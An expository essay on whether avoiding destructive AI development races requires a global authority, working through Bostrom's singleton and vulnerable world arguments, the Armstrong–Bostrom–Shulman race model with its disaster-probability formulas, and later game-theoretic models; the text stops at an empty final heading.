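# Whether Avoiding Destructive AI Arms Races Requires Unified Global Governance

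## Bostrom's claim and the terms of the question

In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to those the others have or may soon have. No world government can order them to stop, and states can leave the international organisations they set up. Some thinkers have concluded that dangerous races will continue until one authority governs everybody. Others expect treaties, inspections and mutual fear to limit the danger well enough. The disagreement now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies compete as well as states and part of the danger comes from the speed of development.

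In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) made a very general case for a single authority. He defined a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at its highest level. A good singleton, he wrote, "would solve certain fundamental coordination problems that may be unsolvable" in a world with "a large number of independent agencies at the top level". The first problem he listed was "dangerous arms races that could cause enormous destruction or even extinction", including races in future weapons based on nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). The others were a scramble to colonise space that would use up its resources, extreme inequality after one state or group gains a decisive technological lead, and evolutionary pressures that end in dystopia.

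The words "may be" in that sentence raise only a possibility, and "certain" leaves room for problems that independent states can solve. Bostrom grants in a footnote to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a longer paper of 2019, that they did solve one, ozone depletion, through the Montreal Protocol. The sentence also refers to a "large number" of agencies, but a contest for the most advanced AI might have only two or three serious entrants, and Bostrom does not specify in the 2005 note how many independent powers it takes before coordination fails. The nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union suggests that two are enough for a very dangerous race, though two parties may also find it easier to reach a deal than two hundred would.

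### Races and collective action

That competition is the standard example of an arms race. According to figures Bostrom cites, the two superpowers' arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986, and the United States alone spent $9.3 trillion on the race, in 2018 dollars. He allows that nuclear weapons may have saved some money by reducing spending on conventional forces. Still, the total illustrates his remark in an earlier note that arms races cost a great deal even when no war follows.

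A development race is a contest to build a powerful technology first. It can be dangerous even before anyone uses the technology against an enemy, because the contestants hurry. Bostrom illustrates this with a variation on a real episode. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed this. In Bostrom's variation, the calculations instead give a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and settling the matter would take ten more years of study. The project's leaders would presumably want the world to wait, but they would also fear that Hitler would not, and they might well go ahead with the test.

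In the AI version, a leading developer may likewise have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and giving up the lead to somebody who will take greater risks. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, expect such a race to reduce spending on safety research, tolerance for delay, and the use of control methods that make a system slower or more expensive to run. The distinction between the two kinds of race matters in practice because a promise never to use a weapon first may calm an arms race but does not stop a laboratory from skipping safety tests.

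Both kinds of race are collective action problems, in which each party gains from a choice that leaves everyone worse off if they all make it. Suppose two states would each rather see both pause than both race. Each reasons that racing will win the lead if the other pauses, and that pausing means falling behind if the other races, so both race. Billions of people can face the same problem. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it some fraction of a year's income, but devastates civilisation if half the world's population takes it. He thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people. Good intentions help little when no single person's restraint decides the outcome. A state in a two-sided race is better placed, because its restraint makes a difference and its rival may be able to see it.

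Bostrom traces the difficulty to what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, his name for the present world order. It has three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
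3. Diverse motivations. The actors are many and have the usual human range of motives. A large share of them pursue money, power or status, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" to mean the absence of any authority above states. Bostrom's semi-anarchic condition differs because it is a matter of degree and includes disorder within states as well as between them. Even well-run countries fail to prevent some murders, and Bostrom worries about what such failures would mean if murderers had far more destructive tools.

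For a race between states, the second feature matters most. Better policing at home does not stop a government from racing, and Bostrom suspects that strong domestic control has sometimes made wars between states worse. The third feature also matters, and it gives some hope, because where only a handful of states can do the damage, a change of attitude in a few governments could help a great deal. He remarks that a world where striking first brought an advantage would be much less frightening if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Such a change would make a race less likely without any new authority, although he thinks it would be hard to bring about.

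### What counts as a singleton

The word "singleton" comes from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In Bostrom's political sense, a singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

Several of Bostrom's examples of a singleton have an obvious ruler. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine (an AI far beyond human abilities) that nobody else could threaten or thwart. It could also be a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world.

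Other examples have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, Bostrom would count the values together with the people who hold them as an "agency", and hence as a singleton. A moral code could also qualify. Suppose the code tells its followers to give preferential treatment to one another. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, outsiders are worse off for not following it, so they adopt it out of self-interest until it is universal. If it prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, it is a singleton.

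A singleton also doesn't have to run everything. It could contain an enormous variety of people and groups with conflicting aims, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might be almost invisible in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security.

World government in the ordinary sense is therefore only one possible kind of singleton, and not every world government would qualify. Bostrom points out that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. By the same reasoning, neither would a world government that one heavily armed region could defy.

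This breadth makes the claim hard to test. Bostrom writes that all possible singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. Under a similar definition in the singleton entry at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, humanity need only "behave roughly like a coherent agent". If the major powers signed a treaty on AI, monitoring worked, and every state benefited from complying, the result would, on a loose reading, look much like the self-enforcing moral code, and so like a singleton. But then any success in stopping the race would count as creating a singleton, and "avoiding arms races requires a singleton" would come close to "avoiding arms races requires coordination", which few people dispute and which gives no guidance on what to build.

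The two powers give a stricter reading. A treaty on AI has no control over taxes or borders, and it may have no means of defeating a great power that decides to abandon it. Under the strict reading, the treaty is not a singleton, and the claim becomes much bolder, since it implies that such a treaty, however well designed, may be unable to prevent a destructive arms race. The risk is that someone will defend the claim in the loose sense, where it is nearly true by definition, and then draw the conclusion in the strict sense, that the world must have a supreme authority.

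### Four steps from norms to world government

One way to avoid the difficulty is to set the word aside and ask who can compel whom under any given arrangement. The possible arrangements fall into four levels.

| Step | Arrangement | How a breach comes to light | What a state faces if it cheats or stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Informal norms: shared expectations, public pledges, habits of consultation | Leaks, spying, voluntary disclosure | Loss of trust and reputation |
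| 2 | Agreements that states check and enforce themselves | Verification, meaning inspections and monitoring that the parties arrange among themselves | Whatever the other states choose to do, from leaving the deal to sanctions or force |
| 3 | A global authority for advanced AI only | The authority's own inspectors | Orders on AI that bind every state, and the means to carry them out |
| 4 | A world government | Its own police and inspectors | Binding orders in any matter |

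The largest jump is from the second step to the third, where a state can no longer refuse or withdraw its consent. At the second step, a state can decline to sign an agreement, or leave it later and face the other states' response. An international agency may employ hundreds of inspectors and still belong at the second step if a government can refuse them entry and the agency has to ask other governments for help.

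The remedy Bostrom sketches for nuclear weapons, in a world where striking first is an advantage, best illustrates what the third step might involve. The authority would order every state to dismantle its arsenal and would carry out inspections as intrusive as the task required. Alternatively, it could keep nuclear weapons of its own as a buffer against breakout, in which a state rushes to acquire the forbidden capability before others can respond. An authority with that much force would be supreme in far more than its official field. So a body with a mandate for AI alone might need powers that reach well beyond AI, and the third and fourth steps could be hard to separate in practice.

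The scale does not exactly match the idea of a singleton. A universal moral code has the form of a first-step arrangement, but its effects would make it a singleton. The steps sort arrangements by their machinery, not by whether they work, so the claim can be tested. If arrangements at the first two steps can hold back a destructive race even when a great power sees a large gain in breaking them, avoiding such races does not require a global authority. Bostrom sets the hardest version of this test, in which states stand to gain a great deal by breaking an agreement or never joining it.

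The answer also depends on what "avoiding" a race means. Bostrom considers the nuclear danger unsolved because decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He also notes that nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki and that only nine states have such weapons, partly because of treaties and nonproliferation efforts. With nuclear weapons, the second step has failed if avoiding a race means removing the danger, but it has not failed so far if avoiding one means getting through without catastrophe. Some scholars attribute the lack of catastrophe largely to luck. The same standard has to apply to the upper steps, because a global authority could also break down.

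### The limits of the claim

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he does not say that the world should set one up. He writes that singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and that a bad one would ruin the whole of civilisation.

Bostrom is just as guarded on the overall question in his 2019 paper. He argues that some future technology may make devastation extremely likely while the semi-anarchic condition lasts, and that this gives a *pro tanto* reason to want stronger global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks, warns readers not to take his silence as a sign that they are minor, and "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He treats even the premise about technology as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to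 feel confident that it is false.

His argument does not require the fourth step either. The capacity that Bostrom wants would prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate development races, but it need not make states cooperate on a wide range of other issues. This is close to the third step, except that, as far as this one argument goes, he would accept a single superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. In the paper on AI policy, Bostrom and colleagues list a singleton as one option for averting a catastrophic failure of coordination, alongside intensive global surveillance and strict suppression of dangerous knowledge. They also recommend steady work to improve existing institutions and strengthen norms of cooperation, which belongs to the first two steps.

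Bostrom's practical advice also starts low on the scale. He writes that it might be prudent to begin with partial solutions in the fields where a disastrous technology seems most likely to appear. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not last, and that deeper change may be the only way to gain a *general* ability to protect civilisation from whatever technologies people invent. Stopping a race in one technology is a smaller task, so an agreement between a few states might be enough for AI even if he is right that general protection requires strong global governance.

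## How a race leads developers to accept more risk

An agreement between a few states would have to overcome the pressure on developers to hurry, so its chances depend on how strong that pressure is and where it comes from. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of this pressure. The model is very simple, since each team makes a single decision and only one team wins. But it gives numerical results, and several later models relax its assumptions.

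### A race with one winner

Suppose n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winning team's s is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

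A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, and a larger μ makes skill matter more compared with haste. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which could easily decide the race if μ is 1 but rarely would if μ is 10.

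Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. They begin with the case where teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

In this case every team chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

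1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), which equals se. So the expected gain is εse/μ.
3. If the team was going to win anyway, it now runs an extra risk of ε. That happens 1/n of the time, so the expected cost is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so s = μ/(en) when μ is below en. When μ is larger, the teams take full precautions, and s = 1.

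The number of teams matters because of the third step. A team in a field of five wins only one time in five, so its own carelessness has no effect the other four times. The gain from cutting a corner doesn't shrink in the same way as rivals are added, because ε/μ is the same for any number of them.

The formula does not cover a team with no rivals, since the first step assumes there is somebody to overtake. Under the model's set-up, a lone team wins whatever its score, so its expected payoff is s and it does best by choosing s = 1. The model's main support for Bostrom's claim is therefore that a single decision-maker has no reason to skimp on safety.

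However, the lone team in the model also has nothing to gain by finishing early. A real monopolist might want revenue sooner, and a world government might want new medicines sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats the discounting of future benefits as one part of the incentive to race, separate from competition with rivals and harm to others. A developer without rivals would therefore still have a reason to hurry.

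### Why knowing more can raise the risk

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses a precaution level of s = x/(en − e + 1), or full precautions if x is at least en − e + 1. The weakest teams therefore take the biggest risks. A weak team seldom wins, so it seldom faces the consequences of its own carelessness and gives up little by taking risks. The most capable team still wins every time, so the danger comes from races in which even that team is fairly weak.

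If all capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety depends on the gap, Δ, between the top two teams. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must cut its own safety below s − Δ to overtake it. Winning would then be worth less than s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth s(1 − e), so it has no reason to try as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full precautions if Δ is at least e.

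Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall probability of disaster:

| What teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if μ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise the same expression plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

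With μ = 2, the formulas give these results:

| Race | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The risk in the top row is zero because μ is just large enough (μ = en), and reducing μ to 1.5 raises the risk to 0.25. The zero also depends on the assumption that full precautions make a disaster impossible, which may not be true of any real AI.

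More information can increase the risk, as it does for two teams with capabilities of 1.6 and 1.5 when e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, both take full precautions and the risk is zero. If each knows only its own, the leader chooses s = 0.8, and the risk is 20 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that its rival is close behind and chooses s = 0.1, which raises the risk to 90 per cent. But when the capabilities are 1 and 0, the risk is lower if they are public than if each team knows only its own. The leader chooses s = 0.5 if it knows only its own capability, but takes full precautions if it can see how far ahead it is.

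Public information therefore makes a lopsided race safer and a close one more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the gap is small enough for the leader to skimp on safety three times out of four, so public information raises the overall risk. But at μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, two teams face a risk of 0.67 with public information and 0.78 with private information.

This result, which seems to count against managing AI through openness, depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1, 65 per cent when m is 6, and 99 per cent when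 m is 50. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the original model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information, where states know each other's capabilities, is riskier than private information, where each knows only its own, only in highly decisive races. In their worked case, this happens once decisiveness (m) reaches 6. Below that level, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances against a close rival, so both states are more careful when they know each other's capabilities. Having no information about either side's capability is still at least as safe as having private information.

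Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the development of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so extra effort had a very uncertain return, and physicists went on publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty was far smaller, and the American and British governments expected a bomb soon. Spending on development rose sharply, and caution declined. The episode fits the model, but a handful of cases chosen to illustrate a model can't test it.

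It isn't obvious how reliably a lead in the AI race determines who wins. If progress comes mainly from buying more chips and running known methods at a larger scale, even a small lead may be quite likely to hold, which would make m high. If progress depends on new ideas, m is lower, and openness is more likely to help.

### What could lower the risk

The model gives three quantities that somebody might change: the number of teams, their enmity and the reward for haste.

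Adding teams usually raises the risk. When capabilities are public and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 42 per cent to 67 per cent. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, five teams face a risk of about 1.3 per cent and two teams face 3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

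Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a different model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can perform a wide range of tasks at or beyond human level.) In this model, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for each.

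A merger could bring the dangerous technology sooner, a drawback that neither model covers. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, points out that rival teams hide discoveries about both capability and control from each other. Their secrecy makes AI less safe but also delays it, and he isn't sure which effect is larger.

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk in the original model. Halving enmity cuts the two-team risk from 0.42 to 0.23 when capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Rivals can do all of these while remaining independent of any global authority.

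How much developers gain by cutting corners depends mostly on the technology. When capabilities are public, doubling μ from 2 to 4 has the same effect as halving enmity. Nobody can set μ by decree, but funders can favour lines of research in which cutting corners saves little time.

### Two kinds of game

Armstrong and colleagues note that teams can escape the equilibrium if they can make agreements, but whether an agreement would last depends on what each side gains by breaking it. In their model, the temptation is strong. Take two equally capable teams that know each other's capability, with e = 1. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and an expected utility of 0.5. If only one lowers its safety to 0.99, it is certain to win and its expected utility rises to 0.99.

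This is a prisoner's dilemma, the formal name for the trap in which two states each gain by racing whatever the other does, though both would rather pause. It is easy to confuse with an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other will. A few numbers show the difference. Each cell gives the payoff to the state choosing the row:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
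|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If a state expects its rival to hold back, it would hold back too, since that is worth 4 and racing is worth 3. If it expects its rival to race, it would race, since that is worth 2 and holding back is worth 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is therefore better only when p is above two-thirds. If each state thinks the other is equally likely to race or hold back, both race, even though each would get 4 instead of 2 if both held back.

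If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3p + 2 and restraint is worth 4p, where p is the probability that the rival holds back. Racing is then the better choice for every possible p. More trust doesn't change this, because even a state certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back.

The two games require different institutions. In the assurance game, the states need good evidence about each other's intentions and conduct. In the prisoner's dilemma, they need both that evidence and a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty greater than 1 for racing alone. A global authority could impose that penalty, and perhaps other states could too.

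*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues that whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game depends on the probability of disaster. Suppose winning is worth W, disaster means a loss of D, and mutual restraint is worth zero. If the rival holds back, a state that builds alone gains W with probability 1 − q and loses D with probability q, so it does better to hold back when q is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 50 per cent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game. A state prefers to hold back if its rival does, but it still prefers to build if the rival builds, because it faces the same danger either way and might at least win.

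This is a useful correction to the common claim that nobody can risk stopping. But the threshold depends on each government's beliefs, which may differ. Suppose both sides think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, but one puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent and the other at 2 per cent. The optimistic government will race regardless. The cautious one can work this out, so it races as well. Leaders may also value winning more than is assumed in the essay. One reader commented that an individual decision-maker might see fast development as a way to escape ageing and death.

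### Races that last longer than one decision

In a real race, developers can watch each other and repeatedly slow down or speed up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Meanwhile, a safety threshold, which might represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed, g. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. That risk stays the same or grows as the firm moves further above the threshold.

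The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and lasting restraint by two level firms is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
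- Above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of circumstances is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off if they kept to a safe pace. But if the leader slows down alone while its rival always races, it gets 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to make the leader race. The range between the cutoffs therefore has the same structure as the assurance game. Even above the upper cutoff, if safety has already fallen far behind, the leader may find waiting too expensive and keep racing.

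Fudenberg and Koh also come close to reversing the 2013 result about information. When firms can hide their progress for a while, one that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. The two results are compatible because teams in the 2013 model learn about each other before making their only decision and cannot react afterwards. When they can react, seeing each other's progress makes cheating less attractive, which is one reason treaties need ways to detect breaches.

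Giving rivals the option to wait also changes which races are most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. For both states, a disaster is worse than losing the race. A close race is the most dangerous kind in the 2013 model with public information, but in this model it can be safer than an unequal one. A state that is somewhat behind may see an unsafe system as its only chance of winning, whereas a state that has caught up can compete with a version it understands. This result holds only when the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable. If hostility is moderate or the laggard is too weak, the laggard does not use the risky technology unless it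 catches up.

Stafford and colleagues also show that safety research can increase the danger. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy the most powerful version available if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Above that, the laggard can hold off, and above about 20 per cent the leader can too. Making the technology slightly safer can therefore lead states to use it when they would otherwise have waited, which raises the overall danger. Larger improvements reduce it. The model of Fudenberg and Koh has a similar feature, since a lower hazard can make restraint impossible for the firms to sustain, so a moderately dangerous technology may be harder to manage than one that everybody fears.

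Experiments provide some evidence of how people behave in such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game from earlier work by Domingos and Han in which two players act as companies. In each round, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 0.2 probability of ending each round. The more unsafe choices a company has made, the more likely it is to lose all its winnings at the end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players responded to their opponent's previous choices, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. This supports the idea that laggards are reckless, but it is modest evidence about governments, because people may take more risks with winnings in a game than with a country's safety.

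The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the loser's tests carry risk too. Each state then has less control over the total danger, and so less reason to be careful. When neither state knows its capability, enmity is at its maximum and both contribute equally to safety, their precautions can fall to half of what they would be if only the winner's system were dangerous. The 2013 model is therefore too optimistic on this point.

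The other assumption is that safety always slows development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also holds that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. This is probably true when safety requires long tests or delayed launches. It is less clear for work that makes a system more reliable, since customers and armies both want systems that follow instructions. A race would not discourage that work, but it would discourage measures that protect the world without helping the developer.

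Some later models also leave out the possibility that racing slows progress on safety. Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety improves at a fixed rate, whatever the firms do, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) likewise fixes the rate at which players learn to make AI safe. If racing draws researchers away from safety work, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts, these models understate the damage from racing.

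### Whether AI competition is an arms race

Some of the disagreement over the label "arms race" is only about words. The argument about cutting corners requires rivals and a prize but no weapons, so it would still hold even if most AI is commercial software and "arms race" is a bad name for the competition. Emery-Xu and colleagues also separate development races from ordinary arms build-ups, adding that states have much more control over the risks of development than over whether war breaks out.

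Doubts about the value of winning are more serious. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the first state to build AGI might not gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals. It also argues that racing would raise catastrophic risks by more than its supporters admit, and concludes that racing is in nobody's interest. In the 2013 model's terms, this is largely a claim that e should be low. If losing the race leaves a country only slightly worse off, it has little reason to skimp on safety.

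But e represents what the competitors believe, and a mistaken belief that the winner takes everything produces the same haste as a correct one, so talk of a race can help to create one. In 2013, Tomasik wondered whether publicity might lead governments to start racing earlier. He decided that the basic idea was already too well known to contain, and that early discussion would leave more time for negotiation. He also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent the creation of advanced AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, since a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

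The language of racing has since become common in policy research. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, will intensify. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models it as a series of strategic interactions between those two countries and notes the comparison with nuclear weapons. These descriptions may be accurate, but a government that accepts them has reason to expect its rival to race. In an assurance game, that expectation can be enough to make it race too. Persuading one government that racing is a mistake would not solve the problem, because it would still need to believe that the other government agreed.

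## The argument that only a global authority can reliably stop a race

If one body could give binding orders to both governments, neither would have to guess what the other believed. Bostrom makes a detailed case for such a body in his 2019 paper, as part of a wider argument about dangerous inventions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put one back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

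### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for more than a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. By Bostrom's figures, the Great Depression cut world output by no more than about 15 per cent, and most of that loss lasted only a few years.

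He set the threshold below human extinction because he was looking for the point at which the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic political change. For example, someone who values living in a sovereign state might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

Bostrom distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- **Type-1 ("easy nukes").** Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can bring it about. His example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.
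- **Type-2a ("safe first strike").** Powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so.
- **Type-2b ("worse global warming").** A great many people each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the total is devastating.
- **Type-0 ("surprising strangelets").** The technology carries a hidden risk, and people cause the disaster by accident. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter.

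Bostrom offers global governance as the remedy for Type-2a vulnerabilities, which include arms races and development races. His picture of a world in which everybody wears a camera and a microphone is a remedy for Type-1 vulnerabilities.

### Striking first and building first

The Cold War became less dangerous in one respect in the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired a fairly secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate even after a surprise attack. Missile submarines helped most, because strategists thought it practically impossible to find and sink them all at once. Before then, American war plans had relied much more on attacking first in a crisis.

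In his "safe first strike" scenario, Bostrom imagines that submarines are easy to track, one nuclear explosion destroys other warheads over a much wider area than in reality, and nobody can detect a missile launch in time to respond. Whoever strikes first would utterly destroy the other side and survive more or less unharmed.

A rough calculation shows how fear alone could start this war. Assume a state loses L if it is struck and C if it strikes first. If it thinks its rival will attack with probability p, its expected loss from waiting is pL, so it does better to attack when p is above C/L. When the victim can always retaliate, C is nearly as large as L, and a state should strike first only if it is nearly certain of being attacked. If C is a tenth of L, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough. Each side can also make this calculation from its rival's position, which gives it more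 reason to suspect an attack.

The real world may have been closer to this than people thought. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the Americans could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew where they all were. Bostrom also cites research suggesting that better sensors, data processing, AI and drones now threaten deterrence, especially for states with small arsenals. He names AI, biological weapons and swarms of killer drones as possible sources of a new "safe first strike".

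A development race can produce a disaster that no participant intends. In 1954, American scientists predicted that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would yield 6 megatons. They had assumed that one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. Bostrom uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for a scenario in which scientists made a similar mistake in the earlier calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and the atmosphere really could burn.

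If nobody suspects the danger, the disaster is bad luck, since even a global authority would have no reason to stop the project. Bostrom classes the version with a known 1 per cent risk as Type-2a, because fear of a rival would keep the project going. A global authority could help in that version by ordering everyone to wait.

The 1 per cent version also shows why a careful person might agree to the test. Suppose the project's leaders think there is a probability r that Germany will test a bomb whatever they do. Whether the atmosphere can burn doesn't depend on who tests the bomb, so their test adds only 1 per cent × (1 − r) to the chance of ending the world. If r is 0.8, the added risk is 0.2 per cent, which could look small beside the prospect of a Nazi nuclear monopoly.

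Their estimate of r might have been far too high. The memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, suggest that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway reaction with Hitler, and that the idea may have reduced Hitler's interest in the bomb. Bostrom also mentions that many Manhattan Project scientists had justified their work by the danger of a German bomb but continued after Germany's defeat. The war with Japan was still going on, and the project had gained its own momentum.

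Shulman (2011) described the same structure in AI. An accident would threaten all of humanity, while the benefits of being first would go to a few, so each developer has too little reason to give up speed for safety. He thought it very probable that "abundant time and centralized careful efforts" could avoid the danger. AI differs from the atmosphere in that the risk depends on how careful each developer is. If either of two systems could cause a disaster, a second reckless project adds nearly its full risk even when the first goes ahead, which makes it a much weaker excuse that somebody else will do it anyway.

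### The argument in steps

Bostrom's case for global governance can be set out as follows:

1. Some future technology may give powerful states strong incentives to do something devastating, or to run a serious risk of it, although all of them would be better off if none did.
2. States have often failed to solve easier problems of this kind, so they would plausibly fail at this one.
3. An effective global authority could solve the problem by forbidding the dangerous activity and inspecting every state.
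4. Cooperation that governments improvise once the danger is clear may come too late.
5. The world therefore needs a strong capacity for global governance, preferably in advance, if it is to deal reliably with such technologies.

The first step is partly a matter of definition, because a technology counts as a Type-2a vulnerability only if states have incentives to cause the harm. Bostrom does not try to prove that AI is such a technology, writing only that a race to build superintelligence "could" create such a vulnerability "in unfavorable circumstances". The case for an authority is much stronger if AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, in which somebody has to change the payoffs, than if it is an assurance game, in which good information might be enough. Which of the two it resembles is still disputed.

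### What past failures show

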